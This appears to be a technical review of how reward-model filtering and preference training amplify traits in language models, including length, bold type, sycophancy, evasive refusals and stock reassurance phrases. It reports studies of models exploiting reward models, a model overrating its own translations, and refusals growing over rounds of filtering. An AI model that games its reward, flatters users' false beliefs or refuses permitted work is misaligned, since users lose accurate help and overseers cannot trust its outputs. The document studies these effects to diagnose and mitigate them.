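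The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. In one example, the user asks for the capital of France and adds, "I think the answer is London." Across four sets of questions, warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion.

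Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers had slightly more errors. Adjusting for length still left an increase in errors of 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and maths, although the smallest model did worse on general knowledge.

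The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself cause the loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold data may differ in more than warmth. Training another copy on the original responses would have isolated the effect of the warm rewriting more directly.

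GPT-4o had instructions to keep the content the same, so the training data may have agreed with users no more often than the original responses did. If so, the selection shift for agreement would be close to zero, the change would appear only in the trained model, and pass-through would have no meaning. Selection can pass on preferences that no reader sees in the texts, so researchers who test a filter should measure important behaviours in both trained models even when the kept set looks unchanged.

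The 40% figure does not predict the effect of a filter that favours warmth, because Ibrahim and colleagues made every response warmer. That would usually shift the data more than selecting the warmer revisions from a pool.

### Selection before any training

Zhang and colleagues made the first two measurements without further training, by sampling answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applying best-of-n with the reward models from their injection experiment. With the reward model trained on both bold and list pairs, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both formats also became more common under the baseline reward model, whose training data contained neither.

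These shifts are smaller than the controlled tests would suggest. The same reward model chose bold type in 83% of counterfactual pairs. If each prompt had a 42.8% chance of an answer with bold type, and bold answers beat plain ones 83% of the time, best-of-2 alone would raise the share by 16 points, but the actual increase over the experiment's full range of n was 9 points. For lists, the same calculation gives an increase of 15 points, and the actual increase was 7.

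Part of the difference probably comes from the prompts. If a request for a travel plan nearly always gets bold headings and a request for a poem never gets them, the answers to each prompt barely differ in formatting, so the filter has little effect on it. Natural answers also differ in content, which can affect the score more than formatting does. A win rate from counterfactual pairs can therefore overstate how much a filter will shift real data, even when the win rate correctly measures the reward model's preference.

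Shapira and colleagues looked for a similar link between scores and selection for sycophancy. They used prompts in which the user asks a factual question and adds a wrong guess, or challenges the model's earlier answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, then suggests that it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to correct any mistake. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

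The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three reward models. The corrections usually scored higher, so a filter based on these scores could reduce sycophancy on many prompts while increasing it on others.

The researchers split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to answers from another model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. The second model had not written the answers used to measure the gap, so the result shows that the gap can predict whether selection raises or lowers sycophancy in new answers.

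The two instructions may have changed the answers' tone as well as whether they agreed. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model could prefer the encouraging style of the agreeing answers, and they did not control for length or emotional intensity. To correct the reward model, a developer would need to know whether it rewards agreement or tone.

### Overshoot in preference training and reinforcement learning

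Training can amplify a format far more than selection does. Zhang and colleagues started with a model that rarely used bold type and trained it using the reward model with both injected biases. For DPO, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Online DPO repeated this in three rounds with new prompts. They also used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model as it writes new answers and the reward model scores them.

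| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Selection alone can't explain how much bold type increased under offline DPO. The starting model used bold type in 0.37% of its answers. If it did so at a similar rate on the training prompts, at most 1.8% of groups of five answers would contain one with bold type, so a best-of-five filter could not select bold answers more often than that. The DPO-trained model used bold type in more than twice that share of its answers. PPO made bold type about 60 times as common as in the starting model.

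The DPO loss explains how this can happen. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\eta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\eta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from it. This is the reward-model loss with a change in log-probability in place of each score. If only the chosen answer has bold type, making bold type more probable lowers the loss, and the loss sets no frequency at which this should stop. Supervised training would penalise a model for using bold type in 4% of answers when only 2% of its examples have it.

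The higher win rates in the table suggest that the models also improved in other ways. They do not show how much of the added formatting was useful, because they are adjusted for length but not for formatting, which the judge may favour.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the reward gain from PPO that was due to length from the rest. They grouped answers into 20-token ranges, compared rewards before and after training within each range, and averaged the differences to estimate the gain not due to length. Any remaining gain came from a shift to longer answers. They used three datasets, which cover general questions with human preferences (WebGPT), dialogues with synthetic preferences (RLCD) and technical questions with upvotes (Stack).

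| Dataset | Starting model, tokens | Longest of 8 answers, tokens | After PPO, tokens | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 141 | 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 | 117 | 94 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 | 249 | 257 | 53% |

On WebGPT, output lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped, which makes the 2% figure less certain. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the figure was 15%. The Stack model already wrote close to the length limit, so it had little room to gain reward by writing more.

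The longest-of-8 column gives the highest average length that any filter picking one of eight answers can produce. On WebGPT, that maximum is 41 tokens above the starting model's average, while PPO added 130. The reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. If that correlation also held among answers to the same prompt, best-of-8 would add about 30 tokens, according to the bell-curve formula.

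On RLCD, PPO stayed below the ceiling, so reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers more than a strong filter could. How much it lengthens them also depends on the settings. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers from one PPO run approached the maximum length the model could generate, while a stronger constraint towards the starting model kept answers shorter.

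Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a score for being close to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56% to 64% of comparisons judged by simulated human preferences, compared with 58% to 63% for ordinary PPO. The language models that simulated those preferences may have their own length bias, but length alone does not explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-trained model won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers won 48% with an average of 141 tokens.

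*AlpacaFarm* (2023) likewise found that answers often became much longer after training on preference feedback. People preferred the longer answers, but some still contained made-up facts, and the researchers could not tell whether faithfulness or knowledge had improved.

Reinforcement learning does not amplify every trait. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a model against a recent Skywork reward model, its stated confidence stayed at the starting level and rose only when they added a length penalty. Shapira and colleagues found a higher rate of sycophancy in a published PPO-trained model than in its supervised starting model. Because they did not train it against the reward models whose gaps they had measured, this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than their best-of-N experiment.

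### What carries over to filtered revisions

None of these experiments includes all four measurements for any single trait. Where researchers sampled the candidates from the starting model, the table counts that model's own answers as the pool.

| Experiment | Source of the evidence | Pool | Kept set | Trained model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, formatting | Best-of-n | Yes | Yes | No | No |
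| Zhang and colleagues, formatting | DPO and PPO | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shapira and colleagues, sycophancy | Best-of-N | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Singhal and colleagues, length | PPO | Yes | Only for longest of 8 | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues, judge scores | Supervised training on filtered revisions | No | Yes | Yes | Clean answers |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy | Supervised training on unfiltered rewrites | No | No filter | Yes | Cold rewrites |

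The largest increases in length and bold type came from reinforcement learning or preference training, and training on filtered revisions may not produce increases as large. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers. Once it uses bold type more often, more of its answers can earn a reward for bold type, and the next update increases the habit further. With a single round of filtering, the developers collect all the revisions before training, so the length and amount of bold type in the kept set don't change as the model learns. Several rounds of filtering would restore some of the feedback that occurs in reinforcement learning.

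The best-of-N results are closer to filtered revisions because they measure selection directly. The effect could be smaller with revisions, since revisions of one answer may resemble each other more than fresh answers do, leaving the filter less variation to select from. It could also be larger if the reviser adds variation, for example by including a summary in some revisions but not others.

Supervised training probably passes on most of the length shift caused by selection, without much overshoot. This expectation is based on how closely models copied the length of unfiltered data. There is even less evidence for hedging and evasive refusal, because none of these experiments measures either trait before and after supervised training on selected answers. A developer can measure how much of each bias is passed on by fine-tuning one model on the kept revisions and another on a random sample,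 then comparing a few thousand test answers from each.

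## Repeated rounds of filtering and training

After a model trains on filtered revisions, developers can use it to write the next pool of revisions. That pool already has more of the traits the reward model favours, so the filter's effects can accumulate if developers use the same reward model again. The theory of this loop covers models that train on selected samples of their own output. Most of the experiments use preference training, and the one experiment that filters revisions does not train a model on them.

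### Evasive refusals over several rounds

In the earlier best-of-2 example, 20% of revisions are evasive refusals, and a refusal outscores an answer 70% of the time. If a share $p$ of the pool refuses and a refusal beats an answer with probability $w$, the share of refusals in the kept set is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)w.$$

The term $p^2$ covers pairs of two refusals, and the rest covers mixed pairs in which the filter keeps the refusal. Suppose the next model copies the kept set exactly, so that its revisions refuse at the rate $p'$. Substituting $p'$ for $p$ in the formula then gives the refusal rate for the next round. The table uses $w = 0.7$.

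| Rounds completed | Starting from 20% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 34.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 43.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 62.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 24.0% |

The share of refusals in the pool grows fastest when it is about half, at 10 percentage points a round. A developer who starts with 1% refusals and checks after three rounds will find only 2.7%.

Refusals grow more slowly when each new model picks up only part of the shift caused by filtering. If it picks up half, refusals rise from 20% to 23%, 27% and 31% over three rounds. The reviser can also counteract the filter by turning refusals into answers. While refusals are rare, the filter multiplies their share by 1.4 each round, so a reviser that converts at least 29% of them will eventually eliminate them. If it converts only 20%, refusals level off at about 47% of the kept set.

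The recursion assumes that the win rate stays at 70%, which is plausible if the filter is a judge whose verdicts vary at random. With fixed scores, the win rate changes as low-scoring revisions disappear. Each draw in the second round is already the best of two, so two rounds of best-of-2 give the same result as one round of best-of-4, and three rounds give the same result as one round of best-of-8. After three rounds, refusals make up 10% of the kept set in the earlier example where they all score alike, and 70% where most of them outscore every answer.

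### The theorem on curated data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed the general form of this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is an image generator that offers four pictures per prompt, and the pictures users pick become training data. In their analysis, a model produces $K$ candidates, and the filter picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score. The next model trains on the picks. The refusal recursion is a special case with $K = 2$, in which every refusal scores 0.85 points more than every answer.

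The central result concerns the average of $e^r$, which rises at every round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

Here $t$ counts the rounds and $r_*$ is the highest score the initial model can reach. Filtering can raise the average only when scores differ, and a larger variance guarantees a larger gain. Because the average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, the gains must shrink towards zero, and so must the variance. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average converges to this maximum and the variance to zero.

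The variance can rise before it falls. If answers have $e^r = 1$ and refusals have $e^r = 7/3$, the first round raises the average from 1.27 to 1.35, a gain of 0.085, which is more than the guaranteed 0.061. The variance grows until half of the revisions are refusals, then declines. A developer who relies on falling diversity as a warning would therefore miss the first few rounds of growth in refusals.

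If the initial model gives some probability to the top-scoring responses, repeated rounds eventually leave only those responses, in their original proportions. The number of candidates, $K$, affects how quickly this happens. With very large $K$, refusals would rise from 20% to 37%, 58% and 76% over three rounds. In that limit, $t$ rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a weight of $1/t$ on the KL penalty, so adding rounds is equivalent to weakening the penalty. These results assume that the scores never change and that each model reproduces its training data perfectly.

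### When the reward is biased

The theorem applies to whatever score the filter uses. If that score is quality plus a bonus for length, the loop converges on the responses with the highest total, even when a shorter response is better.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with a model that generates small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up generating only aeroplanes. They then scored images by the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This score didn't target any particular class, but the class proportions still diverged because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward model could likewise make a trait more common over several rounds without rewarding it directly.

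The paper proposes no remedy for this amplification and leaves open how the choice of reward affects it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) addresses part of that question with a model in which some of the picks follow the users' true reward and the rest follow a different one, which could represent noise or sabotage. The true reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated, but if they are negatively correlated, that rise is no longer guaranteed, even when real data is added.

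This suggests that a mildly biased filter can keep improving quality while amplifying a trait. However, that depends on how score correlates with quality among the current model's outputs, and this correlation can change. Once the poor revisions are gone, the remaining high-scoring ones may include good short answers and padded mediocre ones. Among those, a higher score could go with lower quality.

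Other follow-ups examine who supplies the scores and the data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that selecting data by a narrow, local standard removes diversity at a power-law rate, and proposes that several parties score the data against a shared reference instead. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), two models train on each other's outputs, and selecting more of one model's data by human preference can lower that model's alignment with its users. Similar interactions could occur in a pipeline where one model answers and another revises.

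A model that scores its own outputs has no outside check. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of this in which the reward for a response is the log-probability the model already assigns to it. Training then makes likely responses even more likely, so a habit such as opening with a heading could strengthen because it is already common.

### Response length in iterative preference training

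*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known record of growth over rounds. A version of Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO, and the resulting model repeated the process.

| Model | Average length on AlpacaEval | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings as a judge |
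|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| One round of self-rewarding | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Two rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

Answer length rose by 42% and then by 64%. Yuan and colleagues note that this may have contributed to the higher win rates, which were based on GPT-4's judgments. Their own blind ratings also favoured the later models but did not control for length. The model became a more accurate judge as its answers grew longer, so length can still increase when a scorer agrees better with people.

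Selection alone would add less length each round. In the earlier length example, three rounds of best-of-4 would add about 25, 17 and 14 tokens, because each round leaves less variation in score. The accelerating growth is probably due largely to DPO, which can make a trait more frequent in the model's output than it was in the chosen answers. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only high-scoring answers to the training data, which is closer to filtering revisions, and found that it did not help.

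Training against a fixed reward model produced even longer answers. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds using Starling-RM-34B. This reward model had done well on safe and unsafe prompts in the refusal tests. Average answer length rose from 1,376 to about 5,600, and the answers contained repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. The final model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Preview, but 45.5% after adjusting for length. Adding a length penalty from the second round onwards reduced the average length to 2,045 and raised the adjusted win rate to 50.5%.

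Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, corrected the data instead of the training loss. Their method, DICE, scores each response by how much DPO training has raised its probability under the model. Among 16 responses to each prompt, the highest-scoring response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-scoring one. They subtracted a fixed penalty per character from every score, choosing the penalty that brought this average gap closest to zero. A penalty of 0.023 per character changed the gap to −21 characters.

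The table shows one round of training starting from Zephyr, which had an adjusted win rate of 12.7% before training. The last two columns show results for models trained only on the newly generated pairs.

| Length penalty | Average length | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.3% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.9% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% |

The balanced data gave shorter answers and a better adjusted win rate, while doubling the length penalty made the answers much shorter and worse. A developer could apply the same search to filtered revisions, choosing the penalty that makes the kept revisions as long, on average, as those in the pool. But where longer revisions really are better, this penalty would discard useful content.

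### Revisions scored by their own writer

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied repeated filtering of revisions without training between rounds. Each of six language models wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it. The model accepted a rewrite only if it scored the new version higher than the old one, which is the improvement rule with the reviser as the scorer.

One of the tasks was translation from Yoruba to English. GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two rewrites, the translation still had this error, but the speaker "elaborated" instead of "added". GPT-4 had raised its score for the translation from −11 to 0, the mark for a perfect translation, while the human score stayed at −11.

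A human rater checked 50 examples from before and after ten rounds of rewriting and found no measurable improvement in the translations of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Gemini. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its own translations by an average of 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end, and Gemini by 9.6 and 17.6. An automatic measure showed steady gains in fluency and understandability, so the rewriting did improve the texts in ways the task had not asked for.

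Some of the growing gap could come from rewrites that scored high by chance. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations from a different system, with no selection. All three overrated the paraphrases more than the originals, mainly because quality fell while the models rated the new wording as an improvement. This result is better evidence than the growing gap of a preference for their own style.

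GPT-3.5 did improve at writing texts that contain about 30 given concepts. It covered all of them in about 2% of texts at first and about 20% by the fifth round, though its own estimate of the improvement was much higher. In translation, feedback from a tool with access to a correct translation reduced the overrating and actually improved the translations. A pipeline without reference answers can't use that tool, but a different model or a person can score a sample of its revisions.

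### Limits on the growth

Refusals stop becoming more common once every revision is a refusal, but by then the model has lost the behaviour the developers wanted. The developers need a way to stop the increase earlier.

Mixing in data from outside the loop can limit how far the model drifts. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the training data in every round includes enough of a fixed reference set, such as human-written text or samples from the initial model, the model stays within a bounded distance of that set. Its average reward still ends up higher than that of the reference data. In their confidence experiment, the class proportions stayed roughly even when two thirds of the images were real.

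For best-of-2, the bound has a simple explanation when one third of the data is filtered. Selection can at most double the frequency of a response. If $m$ is the largest factor by which any response has become more common than in the reference set, then $m \le \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2m$, so $m$ cannot exceed 2. Refusals that make up 20% of the reference set can never pass 40%. The recursion gives the level at which they actually settle:

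| Filtered share of the training data | Reference set with 20% refusals | Reference set with 2% refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 24% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 28% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 59% | 41% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When refusals are rare, the filter multiplies their frequency by 1.4, so they can persist across rounds once filtered data makes up more than about 71% of the mix. With less filtered data, a reference set with few refusals keeps them rare. This calculation assumes supervised training that reproduces the proportions in the mix. In the DICE experiments without a length penalty, replacing half of the new pairs with the original preference data did not shorten the answers, which averaged 2,600 characters, compared with 2,570 without the old data. Because DPO can make answers longer than those in its training data, mixing in balanced pairs may not hold length down.

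Another option is to switch between scorers at random. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that a loop that does this with two sufficiently different rewards can keep both kinds of high-scoring output without any real data. When they trained GPT-2 with two conflicting target lengths, its output lengths stayed more varied the further apart the targets were. In their image experiments, however, most of the diversity disappeared when one reward was used for 70% of the choices. Switching also preserves each scorer's biases, so two reward models that both favour bullet points would still fill the data with them.

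Developers can also retrain the scorer on the new model's outputs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, which trains the judge along with the model because the model is more likely to exploit a judge that stops improving. Meta-Rewarding also corrects for length bias.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four rounds of reinforcement learning with small models. In each round, a larger reward model labelled new responses in place of human annotators. The gap between the two reward models narrowed, but gains levelled off after about three rounds and some exploitation of the smaller one remained. Results were best when the smaller reward model was trained on the labels from all rounds and the language model restarted each round from its original supervised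 version. Language models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation.

Restarting from the original model each round would suit filtered revisions, because developers can fine-tune it on each new kept set without carrying over habits from the previous model's weights. It would not remove habits in the revisions themselves, which the previous model wrote. New labels help only if they correct the reward model's bias. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the larger reward model set the standard for quality, so if it preferred long answers, longer answers would have looked like an improvement.

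## What published pipelines and deployed models show

Developers who publish their training methods sometimes report what their filters kept and which habits their models picked up. These reports describe working pipelines, some far larger than the experiments in earlier sections. But developers usually change several things at once and seldom train a comparison model, so their reports can show that a habit grew but not what caused it.

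The clearest record of filtered revisions is from 2023 and covers short summaries. In 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed account of a habit in a deployed model. That account begins with reinforcement learning and discusses supervised data only near the end.

### The longest of five summaries

Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on filtered revisions, a method they called imitation learning from language feedback. For each Reddit post, a GPT-3 model wrote a summary, an annotator described the summary's most important fault, and the same model wrote five refinements meant to fix it. The researchers then asked the model, in five different wordings, whether each refinement was an improvement, and kept the one with the highest average probability of a "yes". They fine-tuned another GPT-3 model on the refinements they kept.

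The researchers also compared this scorer with several alternatives on 200 posts. People ranked the refinements, and the table shows how often the refinement each method chose beat a randomly chosen one.

| Method of choosing | Win rate against a random refinement |
|---|---|
| Longest refinement | 65.0% |
| OPT reward model, trained on 5,000 comparisons | 63.3% |
| GPT-3 reward model, trained on 5,000 comparisons | 61.8% |
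| Average of five yes-or-no questions (adopted) | 56.0% |
| Similarity to the annotator's feedback | 48.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points. The length rule therefore did somewhat better than the adopted scorer, by about two standard errors, and about as well as the trained reward models.

Longer summaries were probably better in this task, though the people ranking them could have had a length bias. In 77% of cases, the annotators' feedback was about how well the summary covered the important information in the post. The first summaries averaged 29.3 tokens, while the annotators' own ideal summaries averaged 41.0. Adding a missing fact usually makes a refinement longer, and the 48-token limit left little room for padding.

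The 48-token limit may also have made the length rule work better. When the model reached the limit, it stopped writing, and the researchers then deleted any unfinished final sentence. A refinement cut this way could lose its last point and end up short, so choosing the longest text would tend to avoid these truncated refinements.

The people ranking the summaries may still have partly favored length itself. To test this, the researchers would have needed padded and concise refinements with the same facts. The result also doesn't support choosing the longest revision when there is no length limit. In the controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, where the longer answers had more room for filler, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time.

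The two trained reward models may have learned little more than the length rule. They learned from comparisons of short summaries, where the longer summary probably covered more of the post. Testing them on refinements of equal length would show whether they can recognise quality by anything other than length.

Rewriting improved the summaries more than filtering did. People preferred a random refinement to the original summary 63.9% of the time, and preferred the adopted scorer's choice 69.1% of the time. The scorer's choices also fixed the annotator's main complaint more often, 57.4% of the time compared with 49.6% for random refinements.

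After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the model trained on the chosen refinements beat human-written summaries 31.3% of the time. A model trained on the human summaries did so 28.9% of the time, and one trained on the unrefined first summaries did so 27.3% of the time. None of these models was trained on randomly chosen refinements, so the comparisons do not show what the filter contributed.

Training on refinements also changed the model more than training on human summaries did, with a KL divergence from the starting model of 1.10 versus 0.55. Scheurer and colleagues had expected refinements to be closer to what the model already wrote. They suggest that the larger change may partly explain the better results. The change could also include stylistic habits, but a single divergence figure would not show this.

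### Harmlessness, helpfulness and stock phrases

In the Constitutional AI experiments, later revisions scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness, so the revisions a filter kept would depend on which of the two it scored.

If a harmlessness filter favours later revisions, it would affect style as well as safety. Later revisions have been rewritten more times, so a phrase the reviser tends to add has had more chances to appear. The filter could therefore make the phrase more common even if the phrase itself doesn't raise a revision's score.

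The opposite trends do not show that either scorer was wrong, because both scored answers to prompts written to provoke harm. The original answer to the wifi question, for example, does more of what the user asked. Bai and colleagues warned that preference-model scores become less reliable at high values. The last revisions had the highest harmlessness scores, so part of their apparent gain may be scoring error.

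When Meta built Llama 2-Chat in 2023, it trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and it also used the safety model as a filter. For prompts that invited harmful answers, Meta generated a second answer under an added instruction, such as one telling the model to be responsible. It kept the second answer only if the safety model scored it higher than the original. This is the improvement rule applied to a new answer instead of a revision.

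Here the filter probably reduced evasiveness. The added instruction helped most when the original answer was poor. When the original was already good, the instruction could produce a vague answer full of generic concerns, which the rule let the developers discard if it scored lower than the original. They did not use the instruction on ordinary prompts, where it led to more unnecessary refusals. The filter's benefit depends on the safety reward model, since one that favoured generic concern would have passed more of the vague answers.

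In the later reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, too much training could make the assistant overly harsh, or lead it to add reassurance to most of its replies to provocative prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, it explained why the idea is false and harmful, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offered to listen.

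A sentence like this fits almost any reply, so if a preference model gives it even a small bonus, a model can raise its average score by adding the sentence everywhere. This is probably how the habit grew. Best-of-N filtering could favour the same sentence, but only if the reviser had already written it in some of the revisions.

Bai and colleagues describe several changes that seemed to help. They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, it gave nearly all the probability to one response, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

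The Bradley-Terry formula shows why softer labels could help. To match a label of 99%, the preference model must score the two responses 4.6 points apart, while a label of 60% requires a gap of only 0.4. Training on near-certain labels can therefore lead the model to give a much larger bonus to a stock phrase that often appears in winning responses.

### Habits that come from the reviser

A habit can enter the training data without a filter. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI method with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than the original 52-billion-parameter one. Zhang first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of its own revisions without filtering them by score. GPT-4o then chose the less harmful of two new answers to each question, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices using DPO.

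The final model gave harmful answers in 42% of attempts to elicit them, compared with 71% for the baseline. Its average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.05 to 5.46. It also tended to repeat pleasantries at the end of its answers. In one example, it repeatedly invited further questions and wished the user a great day, with smiley faces.

Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. Zhang's explanation is that the small model learned the repetition and extended it to whole sentences. The habit plausibly came from the reviser, since the revisions had no selection shift. But the repeated sentences appeared in the final model, after DPO, which can make a trait much more common than it was in the chosen answers. Counting emojis and closing sentences before and after DPO would show how much each stage contributed.

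Zhang suggests that larger models avoid the problem because they generalise better. The original experiment also used a different model family and a different reinforcement learning method, so size is only one possible reason. A score-based filter could have reduced the repetition if the reward model gave it lower scores, or increased it if the reward model gave higher scores to a friendly tone. Zhang proposes cleaning the revisions with a stronger model before training.

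In an example from the same work, a reviser turns an answer into an evasion. A user asks which bank robbers were the most effective and got away with it. The first answer lists historical figures, starting with John Dillinger. According to the critique, nothing in the answer is offensive, but the question suggests admiration for criminals. The revision replaces the list with a reminder that robbery is serious.

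GPT-4o later compared two new answers to this question. It chose the one that declined because the research would take too much work. The other began with a warning about the consequences of bank robbery. A single example is weak evidence of GPT-4o's general preferences, but a scorer cannot select an answer that engages with the question when none of the candidates does.

Some revisers make good answers worse. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, trained a reviser on pairs of weaker and stronger answers, then scored its revisions with the reward model Starling-RM-7B. The line they fitted to the scores was

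$$\text{revised score} = 0.32 \times \text{original score} + 2.37.$$

On this line, an answer that scored 0 rose to 2.37, while an answer that scored 6 fell to 4.29. The break-even point is about 3.5. Some of the decline would occur even with a perfect reviser, because unusually high scores are often partly due to chance. Under the improvement rule, a developer with this reviser would keep most revisions of poor answers and discard most revisions of good ones. If the developer did not put the good originals back, the training data would contain a disproportionate share of prompts that the first model handled badly.

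Chen and colleagues instead trained the reviser to identify answers it should leave unchanged. A separate critic model scored how much each revision improved on the original. They labeled answers with large gains "major revise," those with moderate gains "minor revise," and the rest "no revise." They then trained the reviser to predict the label before writing, and fine-tuned another model on its output.

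This moves the scorer's influence to an earlier stage of the pipeline. If the critic favours bullet points, revisions that add them will get more "major revise" labels, and the reviser will learn to rewrite answers where it can add them. The pipeline has no final filter, so a developer who looked for a selection shift at that stage would find none.

### How Meta selected and cleaned its data

Meta used best-of-N sampling to choose training answers for Llama 2-Chat. It trained one version only on answers selected from the previous version, and that version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reported that this fixed the problem. Training data can therefore lose a skill that few of the selected answers use, even when the reward model selects good answers.

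*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of a similar process. In each round, a recent model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose one for supervised training. Models produced most of the training data, and in the early rounds the data had too many emojis and exclamation points, so Meta wrote rules to remove or change the affected examples. To correct an overly apologetic tone, Meta also identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and controlled how many examples contained them.

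A biased reward model could over-select these traits, but Meta does not attribute them to its reward model. The models writing the answers may already have overused emojis and apologies. Comparing the winners with all 10 to 30 candidates would show whether selection added to the problem. In later rounds, Meta also gave the writing model instructions about tone, style and formatting, so it deliberately chose some traits of the kept answers before any scoring.

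Meta also used revisions to train its reward model. After choosing the better of two responses, annotators sometimes improved it by editing it or by giving the model feedback and asking for a revision. Meta then trained the reward model to rank the edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one.

Training on edited responses could make a reward model especially sensitive to the changes editors tend to make. An edited response shares most of its text with the version before it, so training mostly rewards the few features that differ. In the experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, about 100 pairs that differed only in a list were enough to create a strong preference for lists. Edits by Meta's annotators could have taught the reward model to favour longer responses if they mostly added text, or shorter ones if they mostly cut padding.

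Meta also filtered its supervised examples for quality, keeping those whose reward-model scores were in the top quarter or that got full marks from a Llama 3 model. The Llama 3 model rated general English answers for accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two scores often disagreed. Meta accepted either one because the combination found more of the good examples in an internal test.

Keeping answers that either of two scorers approves can weaken the effect of one scorer's bias. In an invented example, 20% of answers use bold type, and the reward model approves 45% of these and 20% of the others. The second scorer approves 40% of all answers, independently of the first.

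| Rule and second scorer | Share of answers kept | Bold type in the kept set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 25% | 36% |
| Both must approve, second scorer neutral | 10% | 36% |
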